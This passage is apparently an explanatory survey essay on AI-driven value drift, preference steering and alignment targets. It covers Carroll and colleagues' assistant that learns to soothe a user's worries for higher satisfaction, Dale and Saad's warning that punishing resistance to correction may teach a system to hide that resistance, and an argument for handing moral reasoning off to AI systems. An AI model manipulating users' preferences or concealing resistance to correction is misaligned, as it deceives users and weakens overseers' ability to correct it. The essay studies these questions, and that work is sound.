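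Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on knowing what would have happened if the system had done nothing. That is already hard to estimate for a recommender system. Asking what someone would have wanted without an AI assistant may not mean much if they have talked to one every day since childhood.

### An education and an addiction with the same numbers

Now suppose the ten steps are years and the change is an education. A boy rates a year of football at 6 and a year of reading at 2. His first year of lessons is miserable, but after that he loves books and rates each year of reading at 10.

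Or suppose each step is a week and the change is an addiction. A man rates his ordinary weeks at 6. His first week on a drug makes him sick. After that he wants nothing else and rates every week at 10, though his old self would have rated such a week at only 2.

Most people would want the boy to have his education and the man to stay off the drug. But real-time and final reward favour both changes, and initial reward favours neither. Pettigrew's weights can't distinguish the two cases either. If the self after the change gets more than about 58% of the weight, the total is above 60 in both. Any rule that uses only these numbers must give the same answer in both cases.

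Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Bob and Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. After it does, she is full of energy and glad of it, and thinks it should nudge her even when she is tired. They give her the same numbers as Bob, although many people would think the trainer did her a favour.

Real addicts might not fit these numbers, since many of them wish they didn't want the drug. The model can express this preference about preferences only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues say that including such preferences explicitly may be useful. But this wouldn't help with an addict who is perfectly content with the addiction.

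A designer could also add facts to the model, such as whether the person knew what was happening, whether they could stop, and who profited, so that the two cases would no longer be identical. This reply is reasonable and close to Ammann's approach. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on what the model leaves out, but they doubt that anyone could include everything that matters for a system that deals with all parts of people's lives.

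It is also hard to say which facts should count. Children don't agree to go to school, can't leave, and have little idea of what it will do to them. An adult who buys a first packet of cigarettes may know the risks. If we judge a change only by how far people direct it themselves, compulsory schooling looks worse than smoking. Ammann intends to test her account on education and parenting, and to handle those cases she may well have to add a condition about whether a change leaves people better able to make later choices for themselves.

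*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that if alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want. The man could give his assistant perfect ratings every week for years, and the ratings alone would not show which kind of system it was.

### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align AI systems with standards that suit their roles instead of with preferences. A general assistant would have to meet the standards people expect of a good assistant. It should admit that it may be wrong about what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it should help the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It should recognise that people's values can matter more than their immediate requests, and should let those values grow, or even drift, without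 manipulating or restricting them.

They argue that developers already do something like this. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than saying what they personally would like. Their ratings are evidence about a shared standard, which the chatbot learns from them.

We can use roles to distinguish some cases that look the same in the numbers. Parents and governments give teachers permission to change what children care about, within limits, and they can sack a teacher who abuses it. Nobody has given a shopping assistant permission to change an adult's taste in food. Judging influence by role seems closer to how people judge it than any of the eight objectives. But the standard only lets an assistant support acceptable kinds of change, so people still have to decide which kinds are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan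 and colleagues think everyone affected should negotiate the standards, which would at least let people debate them in public.

Despite their results, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it. If Alice wanted fast food after a bad day, a good friend might remind her of what she had said before and suggest waiting until tomorrow. If she had been saying for three months that she would rather enjoy her food than worry about her health, the friend would probably order the burger. An assistant could follow the same rule, but it may have influenced her preferences by talking to her during those three months. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that has learned in training that Alice is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages her to eat well.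 That assistant could infer very little from her persistence about what she would have wanted without it.

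## Could human values drift badly even with aligned AI?

An assistant that misreads Alice's change of mind might spoil her dinner or harm her health. If AI systems advise nearly everyone, a whole society's values could change in ways its earlier members would have hated, even if every system served people faithfully. But values changed a great deal before AI existed, so some of this change would happen without it.

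### Change without AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human values will keep changing dramatically whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace asks Hanson whether values have really changed that much. Hanson answers that they have, on gender, family, work, religion and any other topic people care about. He attributes this to cultural evolution, in which societies try different practices and some succeed more than others.

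Human values can drift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one village prizes large families and its neighbour prizes peace and quiet. After three hundred years, most people in the valley may be descended from the first village and share its values. A plague in the first village could have had the opposite result. As Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's view, competition and accidents like these have shaped human values more than rational reflection has. On this view, the same forces, rather than further philosophy, would give people ten generations from now very different values from ours.

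In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson questions common fears about AI by comparing a sudden AI takeover with an ordinary future in which our descendants are more powerful than we are and don't share our values. He sees three main differences: the AI comes from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting, the change is much faster (which he finds implausible), and a single conquering AI is less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans.

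Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. By his summary, one of their main claims is that how a mind evolved or was trained tells us little about what it will want in other conditions. Human minds evolved too, so if this claim is true, we should be unsure what people will want in a very different future.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, argues that aligning the first AI systems would not by itself stop values from drifting, because values drift wherever they vary and some variants outlast others. Solving alignment might then only delay the loss of most of what we care about. Barnett doesn't know of a good remedy. A strict global regime could perhaps suppress cultural, biological and artificial evolution forever, but he thinks this might be worse than the drift.

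One objection is that aligned AI systems would hold most of the world's power, so they could intervene whenever human values drifted too far. Barnett accepts that a strong enough force could prevent drift. But somebody would have to decide how much drift to allow, and systems that faithfully serve each generation have no reason to enforce limits that people no longer want.

### Is drift as bad as replacement?

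Suppose Hanson is right that our distant descendants will care about things as worthless to us as a universe full of paperclips. Carlsmith points out that this would be no reason to worry less about AI. Anyone who wants the future to contain something valuable would also have to worry about future people, and try harder to influence what they care about.

Hanson might ask whether we're glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because nearly everyone is glad that nobody gave them different values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad to have those values too. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after thinking it through, would be glad that they didn't control us.

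Aristotle defended slavery. If he would have agreed that it was wrong once we explained why, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning caused much of the change in values. If the Greeks would still be horrified by our values after full reflection, this suggests that we would be horrified by our descendants.

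Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks would be less horrified than Hanson thinks. He admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with controlling future people's values, even when his own argument recommends it. He doesn't consider it brainwashing to influence which people will exist, because that alters nobody's mind, but it still lets one generation decide a great deal for all the others.

If drift did lead to values that alien, and only the distant future mattered, the loss would be about as great as if a misaligned AI replaced us. But most people also care about what happens on the way. A misaligned AI might kill everyone now alive, while ordinary drift kills nobody by itself and gives people centuries to notice it and object. Human nature has also limited how far values can drift. We still enjoy music, sunshine and our children's laughter, as the ancient Greeks did, but a misaligned AI might not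 care about any of these.

Judging by history, the two losses are therefore not comparable. They would become more alike if human values drifted faster and human nature stopped limiting the drift, which an aligned superintelligence might help bring about.

### A loop that people approve at every step

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, thinks we could solve alignment and still lose everything. Some premises of his argument are much more secure than others.

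He first assumes that an aligned superintelligence serves what people want. It would go beyond what they say they want, since it could study psychology, culture and the brain until it understood them better than they understand themselves. It would also keep this knowledge up to date, as a company keeps studying its customers to avoid making products that are fifty years out of fashion. This assumption holds if the AI is aligned to whatever people want at the time, but not for every alignment target.

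His second premise is that superintelligence would make it easy to change what people want. Human values have a genetic part, which is much the same everywhere, and a cultural part, which changes fairly slowly. Persuasive media tailored to each person could speed up cultural change, while genetic engineering, brain implants and new drugs could change the rest. Drugs such as Ozempic already reduce appetite, and Dearnaley imagines that each human drive could have one drug to weaken it and another to strengthen it. Children would inherit genetic changes, which would have no natural tendency to reverse. Most of this technology doesn't exist yet, but it would be surprising if a superintelligence could develop none of it.

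The third premise is that the system can't avoid influencing people. Even if it never tried to persuade anyone, it would change how people live, and therefore what they care about. Chess programs have affected people's attitudes to chess just by existing. As with a single user, it may not make sense to ask what people would have wanted without AI.

Together, these premises create a feedback loop in which the system follows people's values and those values change in response to what the system does. Dearnaley compares this to mounting a weathervane on a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points. The car would follow the vane perfectly, but its own movement would help turn the vane.

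Such a loop might settle, swing back and forth, run off in one direction, or wander without coming back. Dearnaley isn't sure which is most likely, but he puts the risk of losing everything we value in this way at roughly 50%. This is the weakest part of the argument, because we can't infer much about how likely a complicated system is to wander from the fact that it could.

Finally, he argues that most people could approve each change, while the people at the start would reject the result. Suppose a safe genetic treatment removes the urge to be cruel, and nearly everyone wants it. Their children decide that anger causes most of the remaining quarrels, and remove that too. The next generation dulls grief, which is now the worst pain left. People who hardly grieve have less reason to value close attachments, so their descendants let those fade. Eventually, parents barely notice when a child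 dies. The first generation would have been appalled, even though every generation chose freely and had good advice from an honest AI.

The AI in this story never steers anyone. But if its goal is to satisfy human values, whatever they are, it has a reason to make them easier to satisfy, as Carroll and colleagues found with a single user. The common argument that an intelligent agent would protect its goals from change doesn't rule this out, because the AI's goal stays the same when human values change. In the same way, a man whose goal is to wear the latest fashions keeps that goal when he buys a new coat.

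### Fifty small steps

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation shares 95% of its values with the one before. If every value is equally likely to change each generation and lost values never return, the overlap with the first generation after n generations is 0.95^n, which is about 60% after ten generations and 8% after fifty.

Suppose also that people accept any change that preserves at least 90% of their own values. Every generation will then accept the next step. But if the first generation could compare each later set of values with its own, it would accept only the first two steps, because the overlap is 90.25% after the second step and 85.7% after the third.

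Real values don't necessarily change this way. In all four rows of the table, each generation shares at least 95% of its values with the one before.

| How values change | Overlap with the first generation after 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Every value is equally likely to change** | 60% | 8% |
| **60% of values never change, and the rest change at random** | 71% | 60% |
| **5% change in the first step, then half as many in each later step** | 90% | 90% |
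| **Values swing back and forth between two sets** | 100% | 100% |

Some values probably belong in the second row, because they depend on human biology. The third row could describe people who are learning something and have less left to learn at each step, and the fourth could describe fashions. Dearnaley worries that new technology could move humanity from the second row to the first. This change would be hard to notice early on, because the overlap after two steps is between 90% and 91% in both rows.

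A percentage also treats all values as equally important. A society could keep 95% of its values and lose its objection to torture.

### A target that depends on the system

Großmann calls this kind of feedback *performative target shift*, in which an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values that people later use to judge it. For example, people who talk to AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let AI act independently, and would then consider systems aligned that once would have seemed out of control. The name comes from *performative prediction*, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

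Großmann claims that alignment is not well defined, not solvable and not sufficient. Performative target shift is part of the first claim. He divides the difficulty of specifying a target into a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic one (finding out what people want and what actions will lead to), and a dynamic one (the target changes over time). He considers AI's own influence on the target the most important part of the dynamic problem. Because this influence makes the target hard to specify, it would remain a problem even if engineers could make a system pursue any target perfectly.

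An instruction can be clear even if what it requires changes over time. "Wear what is in fashion" is clear on any given day. But "do what people want" is ambiguous when each of several options would lead people to want what it provides. Suppose a system that runs a country's food supply makes meat cheap, and people go on loving meat. Or suppose it makes excellent lentil dishes, and people come to prefer lentils. People get what they want in both cases, so the instruction doesn't determine which option the system should choose.

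Großmann suggests judging alignment by a target that people fix in advance, because otherwise they can call any bad outcome misaligned afterwards. A fixed target would also prevent a system from passing the test by changing its judges' values. But his argument implies that a fixed target will go out of date. Developers would have to keep a record of the original target to detect the system's influence, and still be willing to depart from it when people had good reasons to change their values.

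His third claim, that alignment is not sufficient, includes a simpler example of feedback. Some police forces use software to predict where crime will happen. If the software sends more officers to one district, they observe more crime there, so the software sends still more. This feedback can keep escalating even if the officers accurately record the crime wherever they go. Likewise, a system might measure people's values accurately without revealing that it had changed them.

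### How far can AI move people's opinions?

How likely any of this is depends partly on how much influence AI has. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared these people with others who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

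Randomly chosen members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 percentage points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3 points, and AI by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Further coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve their results.

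The AI mostly won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

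In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI increased the average gift by about 21p, and professional fundraisers increased it by about 7p.

Most of these effects did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also undetectable about four and a half months after the conversation.

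Still, 1.9 points is a lot for one short conversation, and many people talk to AI every day. Nobody knows whether the effects of many conversations would add up, since people also hear from friends, newspapers and AI systems with other views. The AI in these experiments had also been told to persuade people, and a good personal assistant might refuse to do that. But technical alignment wouldn't prevent this kind of persuasion, because an AI perfectly aligned with a political campaign would persuade voters as well as it could.

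### When AI learns from the people it influences

People also influence AI, which creates a feedback loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an AI learns people's beliefs, repeats them back, and then learns from the result.

In their mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate some unknown quantity. Everyone takes measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result, and people use it to update their own beliefs. They treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count those views twice. The AI then learns from their overconfidence. Let M be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on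 a false answer if

M × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which evidence grows or shrinks each time it goes round the loop. If it is below 1, the recycled evidence fades and people find the truth, but if it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows until errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 people, the factor exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

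The threshold looks alarmingly low for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge counteract the loop. The people in the model also never realise that the AI is repeating their own views, and if they did, they could discount what it told them.

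Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy had a belief about one of four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, each copy consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had seen the whole group's beliefs. On all four topics, the group's beliefs converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the copies followed instructions to trust the authority and never received new evidence.

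They analysed 837,989 real conversations between people and ChatGPT models over a year, measuring the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. By their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study, as it would if newer models were feeding people's own ideas back to them. In a separate analysis of the most active users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

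Qiu and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't know what caused the falls. People might, for example, have started using the new versions for different tasks. Their hypothesis also differs from Dearnaley's, because they expect people's views to converge and then stop changing. The same kind of loop could lead to fixed values in one society and continual drift in another.

### Changed opinions and changed values

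Suppose a woman opposes a tax on sugar. An AI tells her that such taxes prevent diabetes, and she changes her mind. She may value health and freedom as much as before and just have a new belief about what the tax does. But if the conversation made her care less about people's freedom to eat what they like, it changed one of her values.

Researchers could try to distinguish a change in her beliefs from a change in her values by later telling her that the claim about diabetes was false. If her opinion depended only on that claim, it should change back, though people sometimes keep opinions after losing their reasons for them. Researchers could also ask her about seat belts and smoking bans. A new belief about sugar shouldn't affect her answers, but a weaker commitment to freedom probably would. They could also check whether the change lasted and whether she would give anything up for her new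 opinion.

There is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions, but not yet much that it changes their values. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about single policies, so their results don't show whether anybody's values changed. Factual claims were important to the persuasion, which suggests that AI mostly changed people's beliefs, and the effects faded, which suggests that it rarely changed anything deep. Qiu and colleagues measured which ideas people brought up, which is even weaker evidence about their values.

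That is only partly reassuring. If an AI system aims for what people say they want, a change in their opinions is enough to change its aim. Values may also change too slowly for these experiments to detect. A child who grows up with a persuasive assistant will have thousands of conversations with it before forming settled values, and no study has lasted long enough to show how those conversations affect the child's values.

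### How serious is the risk?

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, describes the danger as the *corruption* of human values. He thinks that people, like AI systems, may not be safe, especially when AI changes their circumstances. He therefore considers it a mistake to assume, as safety researchers often do, that humans are reliable and the AI only has to follow their wishes.

In a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano, Dai put the chance that well-meaning AI would corrupt human values at more than 20% if superhuman AI arrived within about twenty years. He considered this comparable to the risk from AI with bad motives. Christiano thought work on value drift was perhaps a tenth as valuable as work on AI's motives, though he still wanted about one researcher on drift for every ten on motives. Dai estimated that about twenty people worked full time on motives and none on drift.

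Christiano said the worry might be right because human values may be robust to familiar kinds of change but fragile under new ones, and because AI might speed up the causes of drift far more than it speeds up our understanding of how to prevent it. He was less worried because an aligned AI could protect people who wanted to think about their values from outside pressures. He thought a bigger obstacle was that most people don't care about preventing drift.

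Dai couldn't see how this fitted with Christiano's low estimate of the loss, which he took to be about 2%. If most people make no effort to prevent drift, their values could drift a long way. Dai doubted that the two could be reconciled by saying that drift is no loss if the people it happens to don't mind. Mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, not just to develop in ways they like. Similarly, if there are facts about what people ought to value, a society could be entirely content with its values and still have them badly wrong.

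Christiano described his own calculation as pretty rough, and Dai said he didn't know how to do even a rough one. The experiments on persuasion don't measure how good or bad a change is, so they can't settle the question either.

### Would a superintelligence prevent it?

Several people have replied to Dearnaley that a superintelligence clever enough to understand his argument would do something about the problem. One commenter suggests that the superintelligence could cure diseases, improve the world by present standards, set up a system to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, and then switch itself off.

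This assumes that the target gives special weight to what people want now, or to what they would want on reflection. If the target is what people want at each moment, foresight doesn't help. The system would foresee that parents in the distant future will hardly notice when a child dies, and that those parents will be content. It would have no reason to prefer the first generation's judgement to theirs.

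The reply works better if people already care about drift and the system acts on this while they still do. The system might then warn them before they dulled their grief, or refuse to offer the treatment. But if Christiano is right that most people don't care, serving their present wishes wouldn't be enough. The system would have to serve the wishes they would form if they thought about drift, and somebody would have to decide how that thinking should go.

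The system might also be unable to predict where the loop leads, because small events can have large effects on a culture and the system's own future discoveries would affect the outcome. It could predict that values were likely to drift without being able to predict the direction. That might justify slowing everything down, but it wouldn't identify which changes to prevent.

### Should basic values ever change?

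The commenter who suggested that the superintelligence could switch itself off also thinks Dearnaley confuses two kinds of value. People want some things for their own sake (*terminal* values) and others because they lead to something else (*instrumental* values). The commenter holds that learning should change only instrumental values. A man who gives up ham after learning how pigs live may always have wanted animals not to suffer and only now see what that requires. On this view, a superintelligence should lock in people's terminal values at the start and let everything else change with the evidence.

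This assumes that the AI's target can be a list of terminal values, and that people have such a list for it to find. Dearnaley doubts that they do. People evolved to like sweet food because it helped them survive, but they enjoy it for its own sake, even when it harms them. Many people couldn't say whether they value honesty in itself or for its results. A system that classified honesty wrongly would make the mistake permanent.

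The commenter may be right that a perfectly rational agent wouldn't change its terminal values because of a new fact. But that is a claim about how such agents should behave, and people's values also change through illness, parenthood and age. Preventing all such changes would preserve values that people acquired by accident, including bad ones.

### When is drift moral progress?

The remaining reply is that some apparent drift is improvement. Few people today would want to bring back slavery or the laws against interracial marriage. Strictly speaking, changes that earlier people would accept after learning and reflection are not value drift. But a slave owner might have reflected for years and still refused to give up his slaves, and most of us would call abolition progress anyway.

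To say so, we need a standard other than the slave owner's own judgement. It might be a moral truth that people can discover, or a set of principles that everyone affected could accept. The alignment target would have to include that standard, since later people's approval of their own values isn't enough. The parents who no longer grieve also approve of how they turned out, as would Carlsmith's imaginary beings who want more suffering.

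Past progress is also limited evidence about the future. Dearnaley notes that for several centuries values have moved towards greater equality and concern for a wider range of people. He argues that this happened partly because it was useful, since a technological society can't run on feudalism. If usefulness is the main reason, the trend may not last if circumstances change. Societies that need educated and cooperative workers have a reason to treat them well, and that reason would weaken if AI did the work.

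These replies call for aligning AI to different targets. To prevent the loop, a system must sometimes put earlier people's judgement ahead of later people's wishes. To fix terminal values, it must do so permanently, but to allow for moral progress, it must let later people overrule earlier ones when they have good reason. A system could do some of each, but only if it could tell good reasons from the effects of its own influence.

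## Can an alignment target move with human values without being steered or frozen?

An alignment target that nobody can change risks value lock-in. But a system that follows whatever people currently want can also change what they want, as in Dearnaley's feedback loop. The builders of a country's food-supply system would like the target to change when people learn something, but not when the system itself has changed what they want.

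Every proposal for such a target leaves some things open and fixes others. How much the fixed part matters depends on how long it would last.

### Why AI could make a fixed target last

People have often tried to make a set of values permanent. So far they have failed, because founders die, successors reinterpret the founders' values, officials act on their own views, and rivals take over. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI of roughly human ability could remove all of these obstacles.

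Today, the founder of an institution can leave behind only a text. With AGI, the institution could preserve a mind, either a copied human brain or an AI that holds the founder's values, and ask it about cases the founder never imagined. Digital error correction and copies in many places could keep that mind intact for millions of years.

Such an institution could also replace its officials with AI systems that want nothing except what it wants. These might still drift as they learned new things. For an important decision, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy in its original state, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its ruling. It could also ask many copies with different experiences and go with the majority. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have is about 0.03%. (Voting does nothing about drift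 that affects every copy in the same way.)

If most of the world's economic and military powers backed the institution, it could stop anyone from building a rival or escaping its control by leaving for space. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could then last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that somebody has solved technical alignment. Better technical alignment could therefore make a bad target last longer. Claims about trillions of years are hard to check, but even a thousand-year lock-in would be bad for the people living under it. Holden Karnofsky, in the post *Weak point in "most important century"* on his blog Cold Takes, names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own argument about AI's importance and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

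Fixing even a few abstract values, such as freedom and fairness, can also fix how they are interpreted. When people write such values into a constitution, later generations can reinterpret them. Many of America's founders praised liberty while they owned slaves, and abolitionists later used the same word against slavery. The abolitionists would have had a harder time if a preserved founder had been available to rule on what "liberty" meant. Writing preserves the word, but AGI could preserve the founders' interpretation too. Builders who want to fix an abstract value therefore have to decide who will interpret it, and they fix very little if later people may interpret it however they like.

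Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could protect an interpretation by keeping its AI systems away from any reasoning that might change their values, but in the extreme this would end progress in philosophy.

### What the ants would leave out

Even a wise founder can only use the concepts of their time. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and tells the story through short memoirs by the humans.

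In one memoir, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans keep building bridges, because they only do jobs that ants understand and have never studied disease. In another, the humans have identified the fungus killing the ants but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

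A third memoir describes something closer to fixing a few core values. The humans must treat the ant hill as sacred, but may do anything else to protect it. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread across the galaxy and make plans to save the Earth from the ageing sun. The ants stay at home, unaware that there are other planets. They might have liked to visit some, even if it meant slightly different ant hills, but the rule doesn't allow for that.

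The ants would have good reason to impose these limits. When the humans are free to satisfy their love of killing anteaters however they like, they set up enormous anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies to spear them.

Unlike ants, people can learn new concepts, and a superintelligence might teach us. Conitzer agrees that people still have a lot to learn, but he doubts that we can learn everything important. He points out that after a century of quantum physics, we still have little intuitive grasp of it. If he is too pessimistic, people could judge most of a superintelligence's options with enough help. Even then, a target fixed today would leave out whatever they learned later, just as an ancient Greek's definition of health would have left out bacteria.

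### Doing what people say now

Corrigibility to present instructions avoids this problem. The system does what the people in charge tell it, and they can change their instructions as soon as they learn something new. Builders have to settle in advance only who gives the instructions and that the system will be disposed to obey them.

Obeying someone isn't always kind to them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines giving a man called Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, but grants it when Fred loses patience and orders it to. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him.

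An obedient system can also steer human values. If it is the public's main source of information about farming, it can influence what the public tells it to do about ham.

A system that accepts correction may also be hard to build. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) warn that punishing a system for resisting correction may only teach it to hide its resistance. They still recommend training systems to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action, as a backup for other methods.

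### Doing what people would want

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is to get box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. *Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this idea to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where these wishes agree.

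Yudkowsky gives three reasons to be careful when extrapolating a person's wishes. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes are. *Muddle* is how far they contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if you offered one and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now.

All three weaken the case for action more than they weaken the case for prevention. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The system shouldn't encourage us to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, it should leave their options open. If it can't make sense of people's wishes at all, it should call a programmer or shut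 down.

Extrapolating people's values could prevent steering if the system always started from people as they were before anyone switched it on, because it would gain nothing by changing them afterwards. But then only one generation's values would ever serve as the starting point. Yudkowsky expects the extrapolation to change as people make more decisions, and a system can influence those decisions. Protection against steering would then have to come from the extrapolation itself, which would presumably include most people's wish not to be manipulated.

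The prediction may also be impossible, since small events can have large effects on a culture. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says one of the proposal's main problems is that human values may not converge. If Fred's eventual values would depend on which book he read first, someone would have to decide which book the prediction assumes he starts with.

In Conitzer's last memoir, the humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. After some controversy, it decides that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer isn't sure the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would hardly be an ant. The Council might end up giving the ants whatever it considers good for them.

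Living people would have no direct way to overrule the result. Yudkowsky thinks that when one person helps another, the other person's "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people are bad at guessing what is good for others and too fond of meddling. He thinks machines need different precautions. In a June 2004 mailing-list message, he wrote that the extrapolated volition could change its own method, or even replace the AI with something else. An error in the first method would then affect how the system corrected that error. According to the LessWrong Wiki, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because he had confused a starting procedure with a description of a good world.

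### Giving people time and a fair way to decide

People could also do the thinking themselves. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, to work out what is worth doing. Until it has finished, nobody would do anything irreversible, such as dividing up the galaxy. AI systems would only need to keep people safe and their options open.

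Somebody would have to enforce a long reflection, and an institution that could stop every state and company from settling space for centuries would look a lot like the one in *AGI and Lock-in*. MacAskill acknowledges that, paradoxically, people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much worse lock-in. They would also have to agree on what is irreversible. A 500-year ban on genetic treatments would be irreversible for everyone who died of a curable disease in the meantime. The reflection would give people time to think, but their values would also keep drifting during it, partly under the influence of AI advisers.

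A quicker option is to agree on principles now and revise them later. Gabriel developed his idea of principles chosen by a fair process in a 2025 paper with Geoff Keeling. Because people disagree about what is good, they need principles that developers can justify to everyone AI systems affect, and a single user's intentions can't provide that. For example, vegetarians and meat-eaters may never agree about slaughter, but they might agree that the food-supply system should label meat honestly and keep good vegetarian food affordable.

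People could repeat the process whenever their views changed. Repeating it every year would produce principles that reflected whatever influence AI had had on their views in the past year, but if they repeated it only once a century, most people would never get a chance to revise the principles they lived under.

Dale and Saad also warn that our ideas about fairness may have evolved because they helped our ancestors cooperate, whether or not they were true. The same could apply to ideas about who should take part. If people exclude digital minds because of an evolved suspicion of outsiders, the process may be very unfair to those minds even if it treats every participant fairly.

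### Limiting the system's influence

The authors of *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, accept that AI will influence what people want, and they try to govern how. In their scheme, a system improves people's well-being as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

- It must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person must not regret the outcome too much when they look back.
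- It must not move their preferences too far from a chosen baseline.
- It must not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- The less sure it is of what they want, the more it must keep their options open.

The limit on regret gives little protection against steering by itself, because people like Bob, who came to believe conspiracy theories, have no regrets. Most of the protection has to come from the baseline.

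Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences the person can be expected to have with the system and those expected under the baseline. The system must satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + ... + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

Suppose the man's liking for ham would stay at 80 out of 100 under the baseline, and his assistant has a budget B of 100 points over ten years. A craze that changes his liking by 50 points for one month uses 50 points of the budget. A lesson that changes it by one point permanently uses one point every month and exceeds the budget before the ten years end. Unless δ is small enough to rule out the craze, the rule allows the large temporary change but forbids the small lasting one. The rule also compares only averages, so if the assistant is as likely to push his liking up to 100 as down to 60, the expected value is still 80 and Δ is zero.

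Kanwal and Tran call their formulas a sketch, and better ones could fix these faults. Choosing the baseline is harder. For education, they suggest it might be a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for people whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and that designers need further moral commitments to say which changes are improvements. So the limits can help by slowing steering down, but how much they help depends on how well designers choose them. If designers reset the baseline for each generation, small permitted changes could still add up.

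### Letting AI systems work out ethics

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought, that people should eventually stop trying to control the target. On this view, human values will either stay much the same for a very long time, which would require a terrifying lock-in, or drift towards whatever spreads most easily. Bentham's Bulldog would rather let AI systems change their values through careful moral reasoning, even if this takes them far from present practice.

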